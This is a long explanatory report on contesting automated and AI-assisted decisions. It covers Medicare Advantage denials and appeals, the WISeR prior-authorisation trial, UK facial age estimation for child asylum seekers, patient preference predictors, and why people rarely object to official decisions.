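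These figures cover all denials of prior authorization, whether or not AI was involved, and KFF cannot separate nursing care from other services. The disputes over nH Predict are mostly about ending stays that had already begun. The complaint's 0.2% could therefore be correct for nursing care while 11.5% is correct overall, but KFF's data do not confirm this.

Figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that they denied 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones, and reversed 67% of the standard denials that people appealed. This 67% is not comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because the new figures leave out smaller insurers and KFF weighted them by number of members, not requests. Insurers did not have to report how many people appealed, so the 2024 figure for appeals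 is still the newest.

An insurer's refusal rate is also a limited measure, because it leaves out how often the insurer requires approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance required approval three times as often, so both refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

### The refusals nobody tested

At the 2024 rates, patients or their doctors appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and the insurer reverses 93 of those. The other 885 stand without a second review. Nobody knows how many of those 885 were wrong, so the table covers three possibilities. Each assumes that all 93 reversals corrected an error and that the 22 refusals upheld on appeal were right.

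| Share of the 885 that were wrong | Errors that stand | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 177 | 34% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 80% | 708 | 12% |

Appeals would have corrected most of the errors only if fewer than about one in ten of the untested refusals were wrong.

About 80% of appeals succeeded, but the refusals that nobody appealed were probably wrong less often, because a doctor with a strong case and complete records is more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake when the insurer made it, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Some reversals gave the patient only part of what the doctor had asked for.

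The 20% row may be too optimistic. The patients least able to appeal are often the sickest, and some of them will have had the strongest claim to care. The trend over time also suggests that it is. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed refusals every year. If patients had already been appealing all the good cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have failed more often. The trend is weak evidence, because the refusals themselves may have changed.

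The way to find out how many refusals are wrong is to have independent doctors check a random sample. The inspector general of the US health department did this with refusals from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. That suggests a number nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But the inspectors judged each refusal on the records the insurer had, so they did not count patients who needed the care but whose doctors had left out a form. The sample also predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which began in July 2019.

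### Two days to object

The woman with the broken hip can object without waiting for a lawsuit, but she has to be quick. The nursing facility must give her a notice at least two days before the insurer stops paying. If payment ends on Friday, she may get the notice on Wednesday. Under Medicare's standard form, she then has until noon on Thursday to call the outside reviewer, an organisation of health professionals that works for Medicare. The insurer sends a detailed explanation of its reasons only if she appeals, as UnitedHealth Group confirms in its filing, so she has to decide whether the decision is wrong before she learns why the insurer made it.

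The reviewer normally answers within a day of getting the records. If it agrees with the insurer, the patient can ask it to reconsider, which can take up to 14 days. If the facility charges $400 a day, she has to find as much as $5,600 to stay while she waits, or go home without knowing whether she will win. If she loses again, she can appeal to a judge within the health department, which can take months. Since 2025 the reviewer has accepted late appeals, and a patient no longer loses her right to appeal by leaving the facility. These changes help with the bill but do not restore the therapy she missed.

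A different process applies if the insurer refuses coverage before she enters the facility. Since January 2026, the insurer has had seven days to decide an ordinary request, down from 14, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. Most decisions take about a day. She appeals first to the insurer, which must answer within 30 days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. If it upholds the refusal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer.

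The health department's inspector general has suggested that this automatic second review makes insurers more careful in the first review. KFF's 2025 figures are consistent with that. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, where there is no automatic review. Differences in patients and treatments could also explain the gap. Only people who made the first appeal get the second review.

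A patient often needs somebody else to make the appeal. Her own doctor can appeal against a refusal of care she has not yet received without being formally appointed as her representative. A son or daughter needs her written authorisation or a legal authority such as a power of attorney. If she has dementia and nobody to act for her, the two days can pass before anyone has read the notice properly. Software that drafts appeal letters saves a relative or doctor time only after one of them has taken up the case.

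Frailty only partly explains the low appeal rate. In 2024, people appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health, an insurer, and 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with its own group of doctors. Differences in frailty are unlikely to account for a twelvefold gap, so doctors' habits and insurers' procedures must matter a great deal, and changing them could raise the appeal rate.

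### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Lawmakers have mostly responded by regulating who decides and on what basis. A federal rule that took effect for coverage in 2024 bars Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. It also requires them to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end her nursing care based on the prediction alone. Federal rules also require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

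Several states have added laws on refusals of care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an AI tool, to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgment, and Texas bars insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make such refusals. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from licensing and solvency rules, so these laws mainly protect younger people with other insurance, and the woman in the nursing facility depends on the federal rules.

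The weakness of all these rules is that UnitedHealth says it already complies, with a physician signing each refusal after an individual review. Cigna's doctors also signed refusals, in a system called PxDx that matches diagnosis codes with approved procedures and involves no machine learning. According to the complaint in a separate lawsuit, which Cigna is fighting, they signed in batches, at about one refusal a second. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a class action similar to UnitedHealth's. Requiring a clinician to decide stops software from refusing care alone, but it does little more than that unless someone checks how the clinician reached the decision.

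Checks of that kind need data that insurers do not yet publish. A bipartisan bill, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make them report how many requests they refused or approved with the help of technology such as AI. Another proposal would penalise insurers whose refusals are too often overturned on appeal. That would give the few people who appeal more influence over how the insurer treats the rest, although an insurer could also respond by fighting appeals harder. A 2024 rule would have made insurers analyse whether prior authorisation has a different effect on people with certain social disadvantages, but the Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

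### The WISeR trial

While Congress considers restricting AI in private plans, the government has begun using it in traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for only a few services. A trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is scheduled to run until the end of 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). Private technology companies, which the government invited to use AI, review requests for treatments such as steroid injections in the back, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

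CMS, the Medicare agency, pays the AI companies for refusing requests that do not meet Medicare's criteria. The companies get nothing if the doctor succeeds with a second request or on appeal, and a human clinician must review every refusal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). On paper this is a sensible design, because it discourages companies from refusing too much.

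The penalty works only if people challenge the refusals, and appealing is harder under WISeR than in Medicare Advantage. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that an appeal is available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. A clinic would have to implant a nerve stimulator that Medicare has already declined to cover, without knowing whether it would be paid. Doctors can instead resubmit the request with better documents, which costs less and probably corrects more refusals. In older prior authorisation schemes in traditional Medicare, reviewers refused 72,029 requests in 2022, and appeals reversed 1,323 of them, or less than 2%. At that rate, a WISeR company would lose very little of its fees on appeal.

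The first results show that the trial reduces treatment. In a study in the medical journal JAMA, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states in the trial with others over its first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the trial did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) and *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describe the study.

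Levin-Scherz, a physician, considers these treatments low-value care but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. If he is right, much of the fall is what the government wanted, and federal officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. But a count of procedures does not show whether the patients who went without an injection would have benefited from it.

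Other evidence suggests that some patients did lose out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) finds widespread delays and refusals in about 1,000 pages of them, along with reports of harm to patients. Letters released in October show that within three months of the experiment's start, the Medicare agency had challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of refusals. The agency found the problems without waiting for patients to appeal. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argues that these problems are a reason for stricter legal limits on automated decisions by government.

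*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the WISeR trial as "horrendous." The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* found longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington State. Neither source shows how common the problems are, because Cantwell opposes the trial and people with bad experiences are the most likely to talk to reporters. The trial is also small, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the services involved.

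The Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, introduced in December 2025, would end WISeR. In June 2026, members of Congress asked the Medicare agency for state-by-state figures on how many requests the companies had approved, refused or dismissed, how long patients had waited, and how many had appealed (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

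## Children and patients who cannot object for themselves

When a US insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing care, a daughter with the required paperwork can object on the patient's behalf. A teenager who crosses the English Channel alone has no relative with him to object for him. An unconscious patient may have relatives at her bedside, but they may not know or agree on what she would want.

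The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, plans to use software at the border from 2027 to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are children. Researchers have built an early software prototype that predicts which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Neither is in routine use yet, so the evidence comes from tests and from the mistakes people make without software.

### How software estimates an age

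Facial age estimation uses a machine learning model that developers train on a very large number of photographs of people whose ages they know. The model turns each face into a set of numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages, so it can estimate the age of a new face within seconds. Unlike facial recognition, it doesn't identify anyone. Websites and some supermarkets already use it to keep children away from pornography and alcohol.

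Testers usually report the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true age, in either direction. The US standards agency NIST runs the best-known tests, on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. According to the Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), the lowest error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. For people aged 16 to 18, even the top systems are off by about 2.5 years.

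People are probably worse than the software at estimating age. Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers* cites research in which people judging passport-style photographs of strangers were typically off by about eight years. This is the best argument for giving border officers the software, although officers can also watch and talk to the person.

### An estimate of 19

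Daniel, a hypothetical asylum seeker, is 17 and has no papers. Age-estimation software estimates that he is 19. This two-year error is ordinary for the software, whose average error is larger.

An age estimate of 19 proves little about whether someone is an adult. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, an average error of 2.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. Roughly 26% of 17-year-olds would then get an estimate of 19 or more, and an estimate of exactly 19 would be about 82% as likely for a 17-year-old as for a 19-year-old. If officers saw equal numbers of people of every age from 15 to 23, about 28% of those estimated to be 19 would be children.

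Shops deal with this by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit, often 25, and asking anyone who looks younger for proof. The Home Office could do something similar and count only high estimates as evidence that a person is an adult. On the same assumptions, the threshold would have these effects:

| Threshold for "adult" | 17-year-olds above it | 20-year-olds above it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 38% | 74% |
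| 21 | 10% | 38% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 6% |

A threshold of 25 would protect almost every 17-year-old, but it would miss 94% of the 20-year-olds claiming to be children. The shop can tolerate these errors because a 20-year-old customer will show a driving licence, but Daniel is having his face scanned because he has no documents. The Home Office accepts in its guide that a margin of error is necessary but doesn't specify one for the border.

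### Which children the software gets wrong

Real errors are less evenly spread than in this example. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the Home Office's internal evaluation under freedom of information law. Its *Asylum by Algorithm* recounts that the department refused because it wanted a "safe space" for debate. The journalists then obtained a leaked copy.

The April 2025 evaluation covers seven algorithms and 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Even the best supplier's algorithm tended to overestimate minors' ages, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was above 18. Its average error was twice as large for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and was 4.6 years for girls under 18 from the region. According to Lighthouse Reports, sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose age the Home Office questioned in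 2025.

The leaked evaluation does not make clear whether the best supplier was Cognitec, the German company whose software the Home Office has since chosen. Lighthouse Reports therefore analysed NIST's April 2026 results for Cognitec separately. With webcam photographs taken by US border officers, the software estimated that more than two thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over. With better photographs from immigration offices, the share was still more than a third. Across all of NIST's photograph sets, it classed more than half of the 16-year-old West Africans as adults, but less than a quarter of the Eastern Europeans of that age.

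The UK Home Office's evaluation included about 500 people photographed when officers first met them at an arrival point. These photographs were routinely of worse quality than pictures of the same people taken months later. Home Office staff suspected that trauma and the journey make people look older, but they couldn't separate this effect from that of the poor photographs.

Raising the threshold widens these relative differences. With a threshold of 18, a 16-year-old West African is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European of the same age to be classed as an adult. With a threshold of 24, he is more than ten times as likely. A higher threshold still wrongly classes fewer children from both regions as adults, so the trade-off Lighthouse Reports describes is a weak argument against one. But most of the children still misclassified will come from the same few countries. Cognitec replied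 that such bias affects all the algorithms NIST tests, that its own algorithm's bias is low compared with others of similar accuracy, and that it is working to reduce it.

### What happens to a child classed as an adult

Officers already judge age by sight. They treat a person whose age is in doubt as a child unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". Anyone who does not meet that threshold goes to a local authority, where social workers may carry out a fuller assessment.

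If officers wrongly assess a child as an adult, the child can be placed in accommodation for adults, sometimes sharing a bedroom with strangers, and becomes liable to detention and forced removal. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported on a boy it calls Jean, who said he was 16. Officials told him he was too tall to be 16, recorded his age as 26, and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. The opposite error is also dangerous, because an adult may be placed in a school or a home with children.

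*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) describes what else depends on this first decision. A child has a responsible adult with him at his asylum interview, and the interviewer should give him more benefit of the doubt. Someone classed as an adult loses both, and the local authority's duty to house him no longer applies in the same way. He has no right of appeal and can challenge the decision only through judicial review, in which a court considers whether an authority acted lawfully. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy, reasoning that people should deal with mistakes by challenging individual decisions.

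That reasoning depends on somebody challenging the decision. But the decision that Daniel is an adult takes away his representatives more directly than any other decision in this field, because it removes the social worker and the responsible adult who would have been best placed to say that he is a child.

Many mistakes have come to light. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that officers initially classed 43% of 6,400 people as adults in the year to March 2026. Of those classed as adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, reports at least 326 such children in the same six months.

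Jha cites a much higher figure from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who sampled 100 initial decisions. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 (76%) were children. This is compatible with the 17% because the inspector's figure covers only people whose age was re-examined. The 17% covers everyone classed as an adult, including those whose age nobody re-examined, so the true error rate is probably higher than 17%, though local authorities can be wrong too.

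Charities make a large difference to whose age decisions are reviewed, and a boy in a hotel that no charity visits has little chance of a review. According to HIAS+JCORE's *Age assessment full briefing January 2026* (2026), the Refugee Council found in 2022 that 94% of the young people it was supporting had at first been classed as adults, before local authorities recognised them as children. That figure covers only people the charity had found, so it can't be applied to everyone else.

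### The Home Office plan

In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced that the Home Office would test facial age estimation, which she called the most cost-effective option. She hoped to bring it into the asylum system in 2026, according to *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, from EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers. The government dropped X-rays and scans, which it had considered earlier. In May 2026 the Home Office announced that it had awarded a contract for Cognitec's software. It is testing the software this year and aims to use it at the border in 2027, a year later than Eagle had hoped.

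More than 60 organisations wrote to the minister in June 2026 opposing the plan (Collings 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*), and Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap it. The British Association of Social Workers predicted "major safeguarding mistakes". The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, however, accepts that the software could help with initial decisions, provided it stays advisory and independent experts validate it first, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*.

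Critics also object to how the government reached its decision. The Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment shortly before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers did so because its members "would have been quite damning". The Home Office argued that the committee's expertise was too specialised to be relevant. In October 2026 the legal campaign group Foxglove was still demanding the government's impact assessments (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026).

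The government's main reply is that officers will decide who is a child. They won't use the software when they are satisfied that someone is a child, and in uncertain cases they will treat the person as a child until a further assessment. The software only lets them "test their judgements" against another estimate. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, is to review the trials independently.

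A second estimate is a good test of the first only if the two tend to be wrong for different reasons. An officer and the software both look at Daniel's face. If hunger, sun and months of travel have made him look 22, they will probably both overestimate his age, and their agreement will make the officer more certain for no good reason. In Allegheny County, child protection staff noticed faulty risk scores because they also had the family's records and the caller's account. An officer at a port has much less information to check the software's estimate against.

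The software could still have helped Jean. If the officer thought he was 26 and the software estimated 17, the nine-year gap would have been a strong reason to doubt the officer. Whether the tool protects children will therefore depend on what officers must do when the two estimates disagree. The guide doesn't settle this and only repeats that the officer decides.

### Whether the UK's new law covers the tool

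The UK's looser rule on automated decisions comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must tell the person about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These four safeguards apply even to decisions based on statute, unlike those in Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR.

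If the decision uses special categories of data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest together with a contract or law. Facial data often falls into a special category, but POST notes that age estimation generally does not, because it doesn't identify anyone.

Classing Daniel as an adult plainly has legal effects, so whether the new articles apply depends on whether the two officers are meaningfully involved in the decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, sets much the same test as EU regulators use, which is that somebody must be able to change the decision before it takes effect. Two officers who talk to Daniel and can disregard the estimate meet that test on paper, so the new articles probably don't cover the tool as the Home Office describes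 it. A lawyer could argue that they do if records showed that officers almost never departed from the estimate, but Daniel can't see those records.

Even if the law did apply, it would entitle Daniel to information and a chance to object, in a country he has just reached and a language he may not read, but it would not forbid the practice. The new articles have no counterpart to the EU's recital 71, which advises against solely automated decisions about children. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that children and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge such decisions, but that guidance is a draft. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. In November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

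Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves them. The government that runs the age tool could therefore declare that its own officers' involvement is enough.

The Equality Act 2010 may offer more protection, because it applies if a tool works less well for certain groups. It has already helped to end one Home Office system. From 2015 the department used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove sued, arguing that the tool was discriminatory, and the Home Office withdrew it in August 2020 before the court ruled. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, takes the case as proof that discrimination law can be in force without requiring anyone to check that a system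 complies before it goes live.

A later tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, suggests which people immigration enforcement staff should deal with next. The Home Office says the tool follows rules and doesn't use machine learning. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool in 2024, criticised it for requiring staff to explain why they rejected a suggestion but not why they accepted one.

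The people these tools sort rarely sue. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, draws on work by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, to explain why. Migrants and benefit claimants depend on the authority they would have to take to court, and they often can't find out what part the software played. Authorities also tend to settle individual claims early and keep the system running, as Australia's welfare department did when it dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt.

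### Predicting what a patient would choose

Daniel could at least tell a lawyer how old he is, but some patients cannot object for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key treatment decisions arise. Someone else has to decide for them, and medical ethics ranks the standards that person should use. The patient's earlier instructions come first, such as those in an advance directive, a document she wrote while she could still decide. Without instructions, the decision-maker should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the decision-maker should act in her best interests.

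Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often leave instructions too vague for the situation that arises. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the 2024 article that proposed the newest kind of preference predictor, begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops and whose brain is badly damaged. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

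The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor for such cases in 2014. They wanted to ask many people which treatments they would accept in various situations, and to record facts such as their age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model could then estimate what a person like S would choose. They suggested that doctors and relatives could treat the prediction as a starting point for discussion, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

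Relatives have a very different role in each of the three uses. In the first, they make the decision. In the second, they have to object, and a relative who is exhausted or in awe of the doctors may not. In the third, they also have to produce evidence against a forecast whose workings they don't understand, much like Arkansas families contesting the number of care hours they were given.

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. They would train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the patient's medical records and her own writing, such as emails and social media posts. She could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments while still well. They call the result a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could consult.

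### How often relatives and software are right

Researchers cannot check a prediction against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so they study patients who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in a given scenario, and the surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases.

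Results for dementia are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies in which agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study, surrogates did considerably better if they had discussed the patient's wishes with her beforehand.

Two-thirds accuracy may be no better than always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in a given scenario, a stranger who always answered "refuse" would be right for 70% of them.

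The first personalised prototype for predicting patients' preferences does about as well as relatives. Its developers reported an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They point out that two of the developers had been among the critics who doubted it could be done. They also cite a model built from interviews that scored about 85% relative to people's own consistency over two weeks, but it predicted general attitudes and values, not medical choices. Earp's team has not finished testing its own prototype.

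A tool that performs no better than a relative might still be useful alongside one. Suppose that S's husband has a two-thirds chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the software has a 70% chance, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree 57% of the time, and would be right in 82% of those cases. When they disagreed, the software would be right only 54% of the time. On these figures, comparing their answers is a reasonable way to find cases that need another conversation, but the software would be poor at settling those cases. The benefit would be smaller if both tended to make the same mistakes.

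The accuracy figures all come from people imagining a future illness. Earp and colleagues accept that this limitation can't be fully overcome. A patient who dies can't confirm that the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of what happened. An insurer's mistakes can be found on appeal, but everyone involved could miss a wrong prediction about S.

### Autonomy and bias

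The oldest objection is that correctly guessing a person's choice isn't the same as respecting it. If a model predicts that S would refuse feeding because most young married women would, it treats her as a member of a group. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version, which would draw on S's own words, partly to answer this objection.

Some critics think this is still not enough, because the decision should rest on reasons the patient would have endorsed, or because she might object to software making the prediction. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, add that an advance directive is an act of deciding in advance, while a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what the patient might have decided. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, and they rank a prediction below an explicit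 instruction. But they argue that most patients have left no instruction, and that without one, a relative's guess is also only evidence.

That reply is convincing where nothing better exists. Funer and Hempeler conclude that more effort should go into helping people record their wishes, and one suggestion from the debate would serve both sides. The software could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she could correct and approve it. She could then contest the prediction herself, which she can't do once she is unconscious.

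Bias is a more practical worry. A predictor based on group data will tend to be wrong about people who differ from their group. If 70% of people with a woman's background would refuse a treatment, the model may predict refusal for all of them and be wrong about the other 30%. Relatives also make mistakes, but they at least know if a patient always made unconventional choices. The personalised version reduces this problem for people who write a lot and makes it worse for those who write little or present themselves differently online. Earp and colleagues would let patients decide which sources the model uses and how much weight each gets. They also acknowledge that rewording a question can change a language model's answer, but reply that it can change people's answers too.

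*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for somebody else. Of these, 21 supported the idea of software that predicts a patient's preferences, but some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. Experience with Medicare Advantage makes the first fear reasonable. A forecast meant to inform a decision can become a target if the organisation that pays for the care also runs the software.

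### Contesting on someone else's behalf

A relative, guardian, lawyer or independent advocate may contest a decision for the patient, and each can fail in different ways.

Some relatives have interests of their own. A husband may inherit, or may be worn out by months of caring. S's parents may be unable to let their daughter go. Most relatives act in good faith, but they do not all think their job is to carry out the patient's wishes. The main theme of the interviews with surrogates was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The five who rejected a predictor said they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

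Public bodies have conflicts of interest as well. The Home Office now has its own National Age Assessment Board, and the Baobab Centre, a charity for young refugees, objects that a border enforcement agency shouldn't be judging who is a child. Local authorities aren't neutral either, since they have to look after anyone they recognise as a child.

Others who could object for the patient know too little to do so reliably. A relative who is wrong about the patient's wishes a third of the time may contest a correct decision or accept a wrong one. A professional advocate may never have met the patient while she could speak. Data protection law does little to help them learn more. A relative usually needs legal authority to request the patient's data. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, so after S's death it would give her parents no right to find out how a model had reached its prediction.

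Often, patients who cannot object for themselves have nobody to object for them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 partly remedies this. A hospital that plans serious medical treatment for an incapacitated adult with no suitable relative or friend must normally call in an independent mental capacity advocate. The advocate can see relevant records, find out what is known about the patient's wishes, ask for a second medical opinion and challenge the decision. The doctors must consider the advocate's report but don't have to follow it, and in an emergency they can treat the patient without an advocate.

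The law doesn't rely on the patient to ask for the advocate, so it is one of the few arrangements that work without an objection from the person affected. By contrast, Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to let an "autonomy algorithm" decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. The software would then be in charge in cases where nobody is present to notice a mistake.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar approach to the Mental Capacity Act for children at borders. In N.B.F. v. Spain, a 2018 case about a young man whom Spain had classed as an adult, it held that states should promptly provide a free, qualified representative to every young person who claims to be a minor. If a representative comes only after recognition as a child, as the responsible adult does in Britain, Daniel gets help too late to prove his age.

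### Best interests and supported decisions

A representative also needs to know what to argue for. English law requires those who decide for an incapacitated adult to act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, but may override them.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options, find a way for the person to communicate, and leave the choice to her. If her will can't be determined even after significant efforts, the committee wants decisions to follow the "best interpretation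 of will and preferences" instead of her best interests.

For an unconscious patient like S, the gap between the two approaches is small, because nobody can support her to decide and someone has to interpret what she would have wanted. English judges have also moved closer to the committee since the Supreme Court held in 2013 that best interests must be considered from the patient's own point of view. Critics of the committee, including many psychiatrists, say that its "best interpretation" is still substitute decision-making.

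The difference is larger with dementia. Ruth, an invented 82-year-old patient, used to write to friends that she would never want treatment if she lost her memory. Now she has severe dementia, enjoys music and her lunch, and has caught pneumonia. She takes the antibiotic tablets when a nurse offers them. A model trained on her letters would predict that she would refuse treatment. Someone applying the best interests standard would weigh the letters against how content she is now and probably treat her. Under supported decision-making, a helper would try to find out what she wants today, and taking the tablets would count as part of her answer.

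Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth's earlier or present wishes should prevail, and better software won't resolve this. The personalised predictor favours her earlier wishes, because it aims to reproduce the choice she would have made when she was last competent, although Earp and colleagues agree that her current attitudes deserve attention. An advocate who sits with her can see that she takes the tablets, a fact missing from the old letters the model was trained on, and can use it to contest the prediction.

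## Proposals that help people object

Ruth needs someone to speak for her, but most people who don't challenge a bad decision could speak for themselves. Proposals to help them have to address why they don't object.

### Why people do not object

About six in ten people whom the US government refuses disability insurance do not appeal, according to Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants and cites official figures for 2025. Officials generally make these decisions, not software, but the figures show how much the outcome depends on persistence. Claimants win 16% of cases at the first step of an appeal and 50% before a judge, according to the Empire Justice Center, a legal nonprofit in New York. If 40 of 100 refused people appeal, about 6 win at the first step, and another 17 would win if the other 34 all went on to a judge. The 60 who did not appeal probably had weaker cases on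 average, but surely not all of them did.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has asked people why they did not challenge a benefit decision. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 people who had claimed Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit that officials decide after a health assessment. Twenty had not asked for a reconsideration, the first step in challenging a decision. Some were content with their award. Others were exhausted or thought nothing would change, and some could not recall reading that they could challenge the decision, although the decision letter explains this. Some people with anxiety found it distressing to register a challenge by telephone.

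Staying silent can also be sensible. A reconsideration can cover the whole award and lower it, as the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* points out. A woman who receives the standard £76.70 a week for help with daily living and thinks she qualifies for the higher rate would risk that sum to gain another £37.90.

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how underserved people challenge official decisions near Chennai in India and in the Boston area in the United States. Neither place used an algorithm for these decisions. In India, one of the researchers met 20 applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community, who wanted the land deeds they needed before they could build houses. She or he met them mostly in groups, and also interviewed nine NGO workers and officials. In Boston, the researchers interviewed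 15 people, including applicants for housing aid, case managers, lawyers and officials. They found many of the applicants through NGOs and lawyers, so people without help are probably underrepresented.

An application in India could cost a family a day's wages before any official read it. Families travelled to distant offices, paid for copies, and met officials who asked for bribes or denied having received the papers. NGO workers learned to have an official sign and date a copy at each visit. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election, but they were still willing to complain as a group.

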